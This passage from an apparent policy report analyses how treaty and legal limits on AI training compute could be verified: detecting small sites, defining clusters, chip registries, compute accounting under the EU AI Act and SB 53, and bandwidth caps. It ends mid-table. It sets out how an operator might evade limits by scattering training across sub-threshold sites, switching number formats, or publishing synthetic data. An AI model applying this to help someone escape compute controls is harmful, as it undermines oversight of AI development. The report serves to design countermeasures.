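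The Omaha figures imply about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 100 MW site holds about 84,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 16 needs only about 19 kilowatts, too little to stand out from orbit or on a regional grid. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For small sites, they would rely on chip distributors' sales records, interviews with people who build data centres, and police investigations.

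### What counts as a cluster

Requiring operators to register every cluster above a certain size makes the verifier's task easier, because an unregistered one is a violation whatever its chips are doing. For a site below that size, the verifier has to show that it is part of something larger, so the rule's definition of a cluster matters a great deal.

The United States briefly had such a rule. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required anyone with a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) kept the size threshold but changed the other conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose an agreement with a far lower threshold.

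| | Executive order, 2023 | Commerce proposal, 2024 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10²⁰ operations a second | More than 10²⁰ operations a second | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory |
| Location | One data centre | No condition | No condition |
| Connection | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Any one of: same place, over 25 Gbit/s, or working together |

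An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the American threshold was equivalent to roughly 101,000 H100s. That is about 6,300 times the threshold in the proposed agreement. The Commerce Department expected its rule to affect between zero and 15 companies.

Neither American definition would count sites with slow connections between them as one cluster. In its long-distance test of Decoupled DiLoCo, Google DeepMind trained one model across four US regions, joined by links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, about as fast as a single site could. The executive order would have counted each region separately because they were in different places. The Commerce proposal dropped that condition, so it would have treated two campuses with a fast fibre link as one cluster, but the links in DeepMind's test were far below its 300 Gbit/s threshold.

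The gap could be large. Suppose an operator has ten data centres, each with half the threshold capacity and joined only by slow links. Together they have five times the threshold, and at 40% of peak speed they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days, ignoring any loss from spreading the work across sites. The order separately required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would have covered this run, but the verifier would have had to ask the operator in order to check. Sites this large would be visible from space, so the verifier would know about all ten, but no cluster report would show that they were linked.

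The definition from Scher and colleagues avoids this gap. It covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the network, so a group of small sites training one model counts as one cluster. Enforcing this definition is harder. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an operator whose small site was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger cluster, and the site on its own would be legal.

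The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is a compromise. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed it by accident. Scher and colleagues also calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which training would need approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it would be banned. The two-year wait is a useful deterrent only if each set of chips works alone, because several sets working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP sooner without any of them exceeding the size threshold.

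Satellite data cannot fill this gap, because it groups buildings differently. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings (usually less than 10 km apart) as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. One data centre in its database could therefore contain several legal clusters, or only part of one.

### How much computation a scattered run wastes

Spreading a run over small sites also makes it less efficient. Rahman built a model of these losses to estimate what an operator would have to spend if every site stayed below the size threshold in the proposed agreement. The starting point is throughput, the total number of training operations the chips perform:

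effective compute = throughput × η.

Effective compute is what a single well-connected cluster would need to get the same result. The efficiency factor η lies between 0 and 1 and is the product of four penalties, written here as

η = s × c × r × a.

- **Infrequent synchronisation (s).** Copies of the model drift apart when sites train alone for many steps between exchanges.
- **Compression (c).** Compressed updates are slightly inaccurate. Rahman sets this factor at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on the Covenant-72B volunteer run.
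- **Diverging replicas (r).** Copies that train on different data may improve in different directions, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. The loss grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the size of the model.
- **Compressed activations (a).** This applies only when sites hold different layers and compress the intermediate results they pass along. Otherwise it equals 1.

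The first penalty has a simple formula:

s = 1 − α × log₁₀ H,

where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α depends on the size of the model. For 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05. If sites exchange updates every 50 steps, s = 1 − 0.05 × log₁₀ 50, or about 0.915, a loss of less than 9%. Exchanging updates ten times less often, every 500 steps, costs only another five percentage points. This is why rules that depend on frequent communication are fragile: operators can give up most of it cheaply.

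Diverging replicas usually matter far more. In the runs Rahman modelled, r ranged from 0.90 to 0.15. Combining those values with the synchronisation and compression figures above gives an η between about 0.82 and 0.14. At an η of 0.82, the operator has to do about 1.2 times as much computation as in a centralised run, and at 0.14 more than seven times as much.

Rahman also adjusts for the size of the model. A given amount of computation produces the best model at a particular balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Small sites have little memory, so they tend to train a model that is too small on too much text. Rahman therefore multiplies effective compute by a second factor to get the amount of well-balanced, centralised training that would produce an equally good model.

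With ordinary 100 Mbit/s internet connections, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute would take about $31 million of hardware and cost about three times as much as it would in one place. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the hardware would cost $3.8 billion, more than 120 times as much for ten times the computation. After adjusting for the model's size, the 10²⁶ run is equivalent to only about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of centralised training. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh when the model is only modestly undersized, since developers often choose smaller models to make them cheaper to use.

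These projections go far beyond the experiments behind them. Rahman fitted the main penalties to models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. The calculation assumes that all sites finish their work on time, that the operator has enough fresh training text, and that a run can last up to two years, though Rahman finds that six months would still be enough to pass the relevant thresholds.

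Covenant-72B provides a partial check on the simulator, which originally assumed that sites could compress updates 16-fold. Covenant-72B compressed them about nine times further with negligible loss. Rahman also takes its match with Llama 2 70B as support for the simulator's predictions, though that comparison is weak evidence about efficiency. The run had at most 20 updates in a round, so it could not test how much is lost with hundreds of replicas, which matters most to the costs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The finding that scattered sites could exceed the lower thresholds is fairly secure, but the estimated price of a run at 10²⁶ FLOP could be far too high or too low.

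### Whether a secret run is plausible

Other researchers think the danger is overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity, across all their sites, to train a frontier model. A government could watch those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of computing, and could share that information to detect anyone splitting a training run between them. A newcomer building a secret network would need a great deal of money, scarce chips and suitable sites. Each site would be conspicuous unless it was small enough to hide, and linking such small sites with fibre-optic cables would require large construction projects.

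The point about cables is outdated. When the article was written, the largest model it could cite from this kind of training had 10 billion parameters. The article assumed that sites would need very fast links, whereas Rahman's estimates assume a connection that many households already have. The article itself warns that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges and might remove the need for both large sites and new fibre.

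The points about money and chips are stronger, and Rahman's own figures support them at the frontier. Few organisations could spend $3.8 billion on hardware, and fewer could do it without attracting attention. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication training changes how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need, so controls on chip sales still matter. The argument from money mostly fails at lower thresholds. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a 10²⁴ FLOP run, the level at which the proposed agreement would ban training, would cost under $2 million, which many companies and some private individuals could afford.

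Heim and Pilz's argument about secret frontier models is therefore well supported, at least for private operators. It is much less reassuring about a ban on training well below the frontier, which Scher and colleagues propose. Enforcers of that ban would have to consider thousands of possible buyers instead of a dozen, and sites too small for satellites to pick out. Even $31 million is a modest sum for a technology company. Such a company has little reason to pay three times the normal cost today, but a strict limit on training would give it a reason.

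### Counting memory as well as speed

Rahman's first proposed fix is to add memory to the agreement's definition of a cluster, which originally measured only speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the limit and still hold a large model. This would avoid much of the loss from training a small model for too long. Under Rahman's proposal, operators would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues have since added this to their definition.

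At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters. Using slightly different accounting, Rahman gets 91 billion, compared with about 240 billion without the memory limit. To train a bigger model, an operator would have to split it between sites and accept the losses from compressing activations. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. In an earlier announcement, MIRI estimated that the cost would nearly double.

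An extra 50% would not stop a determined operator. The larger number of sites matters more because each site needs premises, deliveries, electricity and maintenance, which give the verifier another chance to notice it.

Rahman expects little inconvenience for lawful users, since workstations and standard eight-chip servers with 640 GB of memory fall well below the limit. That is true of H100 servers, but a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would exceed both limits. By Rahman's figures, it would have about 1,536 GB of memory and the speed of about 18 H100s. Every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register, because each needed at least eight B200s. As chips improve, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary equipment. Raising it would reduce the burden but would also allow more powerful unregistered sites.

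The size limit does not constrain networks of consumer graphics cards like the one that trained Pluralis-8B, because few of the individual machines would come anywhere near it. The Pluralis-8B run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, so it would need approval under the agreement, and the clause about working together would make the whole network a covered cluster.

### Tracking the chips

A chip registry records who owns each chip and where it is, so it doesn't depend on what counts as one site. It applies equally to a warehouse with 10,000 chips and to 1,000 rooms with ten each. Scattered training wastes computation, so an operator has to obtain more chips for the same result, which makes a registry more effective.

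Scher and colleagues' agreement would give each state 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available. Each state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory and continue until installation, so that nobody could divert them.

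To limit the number of places inspectors have to visit, the agreement would also bar states from spreading their chips over so many sites that monitoring became impractical, and an international technical body could order them to consolidate further. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers do today. The draft sets the same 120-day deadline for clusters of every size. Scher and colleagues also describe an alternative that would work in stages, starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and then those above 10,000. This might better match the pace at which intelligence services can find clusters, but it could also give states more opportunity to hide chips.

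The registry's main weakness is chips sold before it began. Investigators would have to trace them through sales records and would not find them all. Rahman notes that newer methods can combine different types of chip in one run, so an operator could add old, unregistered chips to a registered cluster and push a run over a limit without the verifier knowing. The registry Rahman assesses also includes chips that can confirm their own location, which existing hardware generally cannot do.

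### People, inspections and money

More sites usually mean more people who know about them. Someone has to buy the equipment, install it and repair it, and any of these people could report the operation. Suppose that each person involved has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 39% for 50 people and over 99% for 500. The real figures would depend heavily on circumstances. One technician can look after many small sites, so the number of people grows more slowly than the number of sites, and an installer may not know what the machines are for. People working on the same secret project also face the same threats and loyalties, so their decisions are not independent.

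Rewards and protection could make each person more willing to report. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and to a bill passed by the Senate that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Neither covers unauthorised training, so Rahman proposes a parallel programme that would. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would protect employees, contractors and suppliers, as well as family members at risk of retaliation. A reward programme needs no new hardware and could start before registries are complete.

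Inspectors could then follow up on reports with challenge inspections, which take place at short notice. These have a precedent in nuclear arms control. According to Rahman, the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year between 2011 and 2022. Evidence from one site can lead inspectors to others, but asynchronous training can continue after losing some of its sites, so Rahman recommends that inspectors visit the whole suspected network at once.

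Financial investigators can look for the hardware purchases. Rahman estimates that a scattered training run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would require about $441 million of hardware, plus premises and staff. Banks and regulators already look for people who split large payments into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and they could look for chip purchases split in the same way. This should work best against private companies in market economies. It would be less useful for the cheapest runs, where a purchase of one or two million dollars could pass for ordinary business spending.

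Rahman rates six countermeasures according to how well they would work if governments put them in place:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state operators | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
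| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. Procurement intelligence has no rating, although Rahman considers it well suited to the problem. The ratings are judgements that assume each measure is put in place, which is a large assumption for some of them. The high rating for registries depends on location checks that most current chips cannot perform. Bandwidth limits also rate highly, but Rahman dismisses them because governments could not realistically impose them.

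No countermeasure rates high against a state. A government can vet the staff, punish anyone who talks and hide the spending in its own budget. It could also sabotage the search for chips on its own territory, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Other states would then have to rely more on their own intelligence services and on watching the few factories that make advanced chips. If a state already had a large unrecorded stock of chips, or could make its own unobserved, even a complete register of everyone else's chips would not reveal them.

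## Counting computation when number formats and chips change

A chip register shows a verifier how much hardware an operator owns. To check whether the operator has kept to a training limit, the verifier also needs a count of the operations those chips performed. Several laws already depend on such a count, but it has become harder to interpret. Chips can now train using number formats with fewer bits, which lets them perform several times as many operations in the same time, and developers do more of their work outside pretraining.

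### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and keep assessing and reducing the model's risks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

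California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect in January 2027.

In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) uses computation as a proxy for capability because training compute is usually proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, and so combines both in one number. Developers can estimate this number fairly easily, even before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission accepts that the proxy is imperfect. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech would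 exceed the lower threshold of 10²³ for general-purpose models, even though it is not one.

The table compares the Commission's guidelines with the text of SB 53 from AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | EU AI Act and guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts, as does reinforcement learning |
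| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | No specific rule |
| Number format | Every operation counts equally | Integer and floating-point operations count; no rule on bit length |
| Recomputing results to save memory | Does not count | No specific rule |
| Training the parent of a distilled model | Does not count | No specific rule |

Most of the detail in the European rules comes from the guidelines, which the Commission can amend without changing the Act. Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

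### Why narrower numbers are faster

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a significand that holds its digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, has eight exponent bits and stores seven significand bits. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) describes two 8-bit formats that developers often use together. The one with more exponent bits suits gradients, which vary widely in size, and the one with more significand bits suits weights and activations. The common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

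Numbers this coarse are usable because the chip rescales them. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit one. A block of very small values can therefore use the full range of the 4-bit format.

Narrower numbers need less circuitry because the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows with the square of the significand's length. Counting the leading bit, which these formats don't store, BF16 has eight significand bits, the more precise 8-bit format has four and the 4-bit format has two, so their multipliers need circuitry in a ratio of about 64 to 16 to 4. Chips speed up by less than that because they also have to add numbers and move them around. They still get faster because more arithmetic units fit in the same area and each memory read delivers more values. Chip makers have commonly doubled the speed each time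 they halved the width.

Most of this extra speed is useful for training. Lemieux and Overton note that DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 both trained with 8-bit numbers, and that Nvidia has reported successfully training language models directly in NVFP4. Narrow formats can reduce accuracy slightly, though extra training often closes much of the gap. An 8-bit operation is therefore nearly as useful to a developer as a 16-bit one, so the Commission's decision to count them equally makes sense if the aim is to estimate capability.

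### Three ways to measure the same chips

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. A raw count doubles when the operator switches to the narrower format, although the chip is the same. Multiplying the speed by the number of bits removes the difference:

312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992.

American export rules use this product, called total processing performance, to decide which chips need a licence. The rules count each multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, and use the bit length of the wider input to the multiplication. The October 2023 version set the main threshold at 4,800, so the A100 was just over it in either format.

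Many proposals for registering clusters measure them in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's speed with that of Nvidia's H100. The comparison works well at 16 bits, where an A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100. By Rahman's figures, 50 A100s and 16 H100s have almost the same speed at 16 bits. But the A100 can do 8-bit arithmetic only on integers, because Nvidia added 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100's generation. If the H100s train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, they can do twice as much computation as the A100s, yet a registry using the 16-bit comparison would treat the two sets as equal.

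Nvidia's B200 can train at 16, 8 or 4 bits. Suppose an operator runs 2,000 of them for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed. The Commission's hardware formula gives

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that speed in use. The table applies it to Nvidia's published speeds and adds the two other measures:

| Format | Speed per chip (operations/s) | Raw count for the run | Speed in trillions × bits | H100-equivalents per chip |
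|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 36,000 | 4.5, compared with an H100 at 8 bits |

Only the 4-bit run passes the EU threshold. The H100-equivalent is not clearly defined at 4 bits because the H100 has no 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. A verifier could keep the 16-bit comparison and get a ratio of 2.3, or compare each chip in its fastest format and get 4.5.

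The practical gain is smaller than the table shows, because chips do not stay equally busy in every format. In one Microsoft project that Lemieux and Overton cite, 8-bit training ran 75% faster than BF16 training, rather than 100% faster. The weighted figure can also differ between formats. Nvidia's later B300 performs about three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so its weighted figure is higher at 4 bits.

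A raw count of operations is better for rules about models, because a model's 6ND estimate (six operations per parameter per training token) doesn't depend on the number format the chips use, and neither does most of what the model learns. If the law instead weighted operations by their length in bits, with 16 bits as the standard, a threshold of 10²⁵ would allow 4 × 10²⁵ operations at 4 bits. A weighted count is better for comparing chips, because it measures the hardware itself rather than one way of using it.

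A verifier who uses hardware records to check a claim about a model needs to know which number format the chips used. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ operations if the chips ran 16-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed. If they had run 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed for that format, the total would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁴. This factor of two exceeds a 30% margin of error, and on a B200 the factor could be four.

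A cautious verifier could assume the chips used the fastest format they support. This gives an upper limit on the work the chips could have done, but the limit would be up to four times too high for an honest operator training at 16 bits. To correct this, the verifier would need other evidence of the format, such as a re-run of part of the declared work.

### Mixed formats and skipped operations

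"8-bit training" usually involves several formats. According to Lemieux and Overton, chips typically multiply weights and activations at 8 bits but add up the results and keep the main copy of the weights at 16 or 32. A weighted count of the whole run therefore needs a rule about which width to use. Using the width of the accumulated sum instead of the inputs could count an 8-bit operation as a 32-bit one and quadruple the count. The export rules avoid this problem by using only the width of the inputs to the multiplication.

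Mixed formats also make it hard to infer a raw count from chip time. Suppose that a B200 does 90% of its operations at 4 bits and 10% at 16 bits. Compared with running entirely at 16 bits, the time per operation falls to

0.9 / 4 + 0.1 = 0.325,

so the chip works about 3.1 times as fast, rather than four times. To calculate this, the verifier has to know the mix. The weighted count is easier to obtain: the average operation is now 5.2 bits long, and multiplying that by the new speed gives 36,000 again. For a chip like the B200, chip-hours and utilisation are enough to find the weighted total, even if the verifier knows nothing about the formats.

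Sparsity can also double a chip's listed speed. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications by zero if two of every four weights are zero, and Nvidia's data sheets list twice the normal speed for this mode. The A100's listed 16-bit speed then rises to 624 trillion operations a second, the same as its ordinary 8-bit speed, although half of the operations never take place. The export rules use the speed without sparsity. The Commission's formula specifies only "peak theoretical performance", but the examples use the H100's speed without sparsity, 989 trillion operations a second. An explicit rule to exclude sparsity would remove the ambiguity.

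Mixture-of-experts models also skip some computation by using only some of their parameters for each token, so 6ND overstates the total if N includes every parameter. The Commission's simplest formula includes them all, but the guidelines limit it to certain dense models. Rahman lists DeepSeek-V3's training compute as 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all its parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

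### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, the total depends heavily on whether it includes the computation used to generate text. For INTELLECT-2, a count that left out generation would have missed 80% of the computation.

The Commission's guidelines include this kind of work in the count for the 10²⁵ threshold. In their example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and has to count the computation for all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the samples are equally long and the same model generates and learns from them, the work is proportional to

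100 × 2 + 10 × 6 = 260.

Counting only the training would give 60, less than a quarter of the total. For models below the systemic-risk category, the Commission uses a narrower definition that includes only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, but a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether that covers all the text generation involved.

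Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes the choice of definition even more important. Take a parent model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. It writes 2 trillion tokens of private text, which its developer uses to train a student with 8 billion parameters. The three parts of the work are:

- training the parent: 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations
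- generating the text: 1.6 × 10²⁴
- training the student: 9.6 × 10²²

Under the EU guidelines, the student's total is about 1.7 × 10²⁴, because generating private data counts but training the parent does not. If the developer made the generated text public, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10²², even though the chips had done the same work. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That is reasonable for a developer using text from the internet, but for a verifier it means the legal count depends on whether the data was made public as well as on what the chips did.

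Better definitions could settle most of these disputes. A rule could state which formats, phases and models to include, and require operators to report the raw count along with the chip-hours, chip types and number formats behind it. The verifier could then recalculate the total under any definition, including one in a later law.

### Work split between providers

The legal thresholds apply to the whole training run, wherever it happens. If a developer performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations with each of three cloud providers, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ passes California's threshold, and the developer has the same duties as if it had used one provider. The Commission also tells developers to count the computation used to produce any model weights that they merge or average. This covers the averaging in DiLoCo, so the computation at every site counts.

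Some proposals, including SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have regulators rely on data centres to verify the identity of customers who buy enough computation to train a large model. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in autumn 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball points out that a provider that handles only a fraction of a run may never see a customer cross the threshold. Ball did not know then whether training across different companies' data centres would work at all. Covenant-72B has since combined the hardware of independent participants, though on a much smaller scale than a frontier run.

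A threshold for each provider can therefore identify a large customer but cannot establish that a small one is harmless. Providers could close this gap by pooling their customer records, as Heim and Pilz suggest, but they would need a common unit, because 8-bit operations are not directly comparable with 16-bit ones. Chip types and hours would be the easiest records to combine, since a provider can log both without inspecting the customer's work. The combined total would include inference and other lawful uses, so it could show that a customer had enough computation to train a large model, but not that it did. It would also exclude any chips the customer owned.

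### When an exact count no longer tracks capability

Better accounting cannot solve the problem if two models with the same count have very different abilities. This is Ball's main argument against thresholds. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers, including small ones, so lawmakers have to raise it. Meanwhile, developers learn to get more from each operation, so small models below the raised threshold gain abilities that once required a huge one. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release, Ball notes, models with 8 billion parameters had matched the original on important benchmarks.

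Distillation is one reason why this happens. The student in the earlier example could have abilities that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to develop in its parent, while its own count stays far below 10²⁵. Another reason is that training thresholds don't count computation at the time of use. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better when it spent longer reasoning about a question. Ball thought that neither of the first two o1 models would have met SB 1047's definition of a covered model, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models.

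Distributed training causes an error in the opposite direction. Scattered sites waste some of their work, so the operation count overstates the resulting model's capability. In one of Rahman's scenarios, 34 small sites running at 37% efficiency have to perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match 10²⁵ in a single cluster. The EU threshold applies to operations performed, so this run would pass it little more than a third of the way through.

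Supporters of thresholds can reply that lawmakers intended them only as a first filter. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the figure an "initial threshold" that regulators should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability. The Act also lets a developer above 10²⁵ argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The vetoed SB 1047 would have adjusted more automatically. According to the California Assembly's analysis, its test combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost above $100 million, so as computation became cheaper, developers would have had to use more of it to qualify.

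So far, the EU has been slow to use this flexibility. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were already pressing for a higher figure and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still lists the threshold as 10²⁵.

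Raising the compute threshold would keep the law from covering too many ordinary models, but it wouldn't address the other half of Ball's objection, which concerns small models with unusual abilities. Finding those models requires testing them, which a regulator can do only once they exist. A compute threshold can be applied earlier, which is its main advantage for verification. SB 53's annual review has to consider this trade-off because its criteria include whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check.

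A compute threshold works well as a first filter in a reporting law. If it is slightly wrong, some developers do unnecessary paperwork and regulators have to look for others by different means. A first filter is less suitable for a ban. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, so the same uncertainty about formats or synthetic data could decide whether a state had broken its commitments. The same limit would also allow more capable models over time. Rahman assumes that algorithms would become 50% more efficient each year even under such an agreement's restrictions. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would then achieve as much as a run of 7.6 × 10²⁴ at the start, although the verifier would still count 10²⁴.

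## Limiting the connections between chips

Counting the operations that chips perform doesn't show whether they were used for training or inference. Some proposals therefore limit how fast data can move into and out of a group of chips, to make large training runs impractical while leaving inference possible. Serving a finished model mostly moves text over this link, whereas conventional training moves updates as large as the model itself. The link can be made fast enough for the text but far too slow for the updates.

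### Fixed sets, caps and taps

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, proposed building such a limit into the chips, which they called the fixed set. As O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, each chip belongs to a group, or pod. It can exchange data at high speed only with other chips in that pod, and its communication with anything outside is severely limited. If someone alters the firmware or connects an extra chip, the pod stops working. A looser version, the adjustable cap, lets a regulator raise or lower the number of chips that may connect.

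A fixed set of chips is awkward to maintain because broken chips need replacing. Rahman notes that Meta had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure roughly every 16 days, so it would need a secure way to accept replacements.

Current chips have no such mechanism, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes hardware enforcement in general as still mostly policy proposals. Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the networking equipment instead, so that inspectors could add it to existing data centres. A physical switch would set each pod's connection to the outside to either its normal speed of around 400 Gbit/s or about 1 Mbit/s. Cameras and random inspections would confirm the setting, and a metal enclosure could block radio signals. The verifier would not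 need to see any code, data or weights. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in under two years, though a state that left the agreement could remove the equipment as easily as it was installed.

Network taps record traffic rather than slowing it. Baker and colleagues envisage devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. A tap's position determines what it can reveal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* places one where the cluster connects to the outside world, typically on a 100 Gbit/s link. The device keeps only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, and the verifier can later challenge any of them. A tap there makes it harder to move the results of undeclared work out of the cluster, but it does not directly prevent the work. Taps on the internal network could capture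 the numbers that chips exchange during a calculation. However, Baker and colleagues list showing from this traffic that a cluster ran only its declared work as an unsolved problem.

### Why the gap looked usable

Scher and Thiergart based their limit on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. With 16-bit gradients, each pod must send and receive about 810 GB in every 6.2-second step, or roughly 1,050 Gbit/s in each direction. For inference, they estimated that the same pod could read 40,000 tokens a second. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so 17 bits can identify each token, and the incoming text needs only 0.68 Mbit/s. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

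Placing different layers in different pods reduces the traffic between pods, but not enough to fit through a 1 Mbit/s link. Even if the model represented each token with just 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, the link could carry only 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the numbers a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250 tokens a second, while Meta's run processed about 2.6 million.

Data on actual AI use support the inference part of the estimate. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer starts from the 480 trillion tokens a month that Google processed in late 2025 on roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which comes to about 0.16 Mbit/s for a rack of 100. Clymer suggests a cap of 0.8 Mbit/s per rack, close to Scher and Thiergart's figure.

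### How much of the gap is left

Scher and Thiergart knew that low-communication training would narrow the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference. They assumed that pods could send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, which would cut the training requirement to 105 Mbit/s, about 150 times what inference needs. Their 1 Mbit/s cap would still make such a training run about a hundred times slower. They called the adjustment rough and expected the cap to change as methods improved.

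Methods published since then can be used to check the margin. The Covenant-72B volunteer run sent about 0.22 bits per parameter in each exchange. At that rate, one update for a 405-billion-parameter model would be about 89 billion bits. The table shows how long a pod would take to send it and how many 6.2-second training steps would fit in that time. The last column gives Rahman's estimate of the hardware cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run across sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents.

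| Link speed | Time to send one update | Training steps in that time | Hardware cost (Rahman) |
|---|---|---|---|
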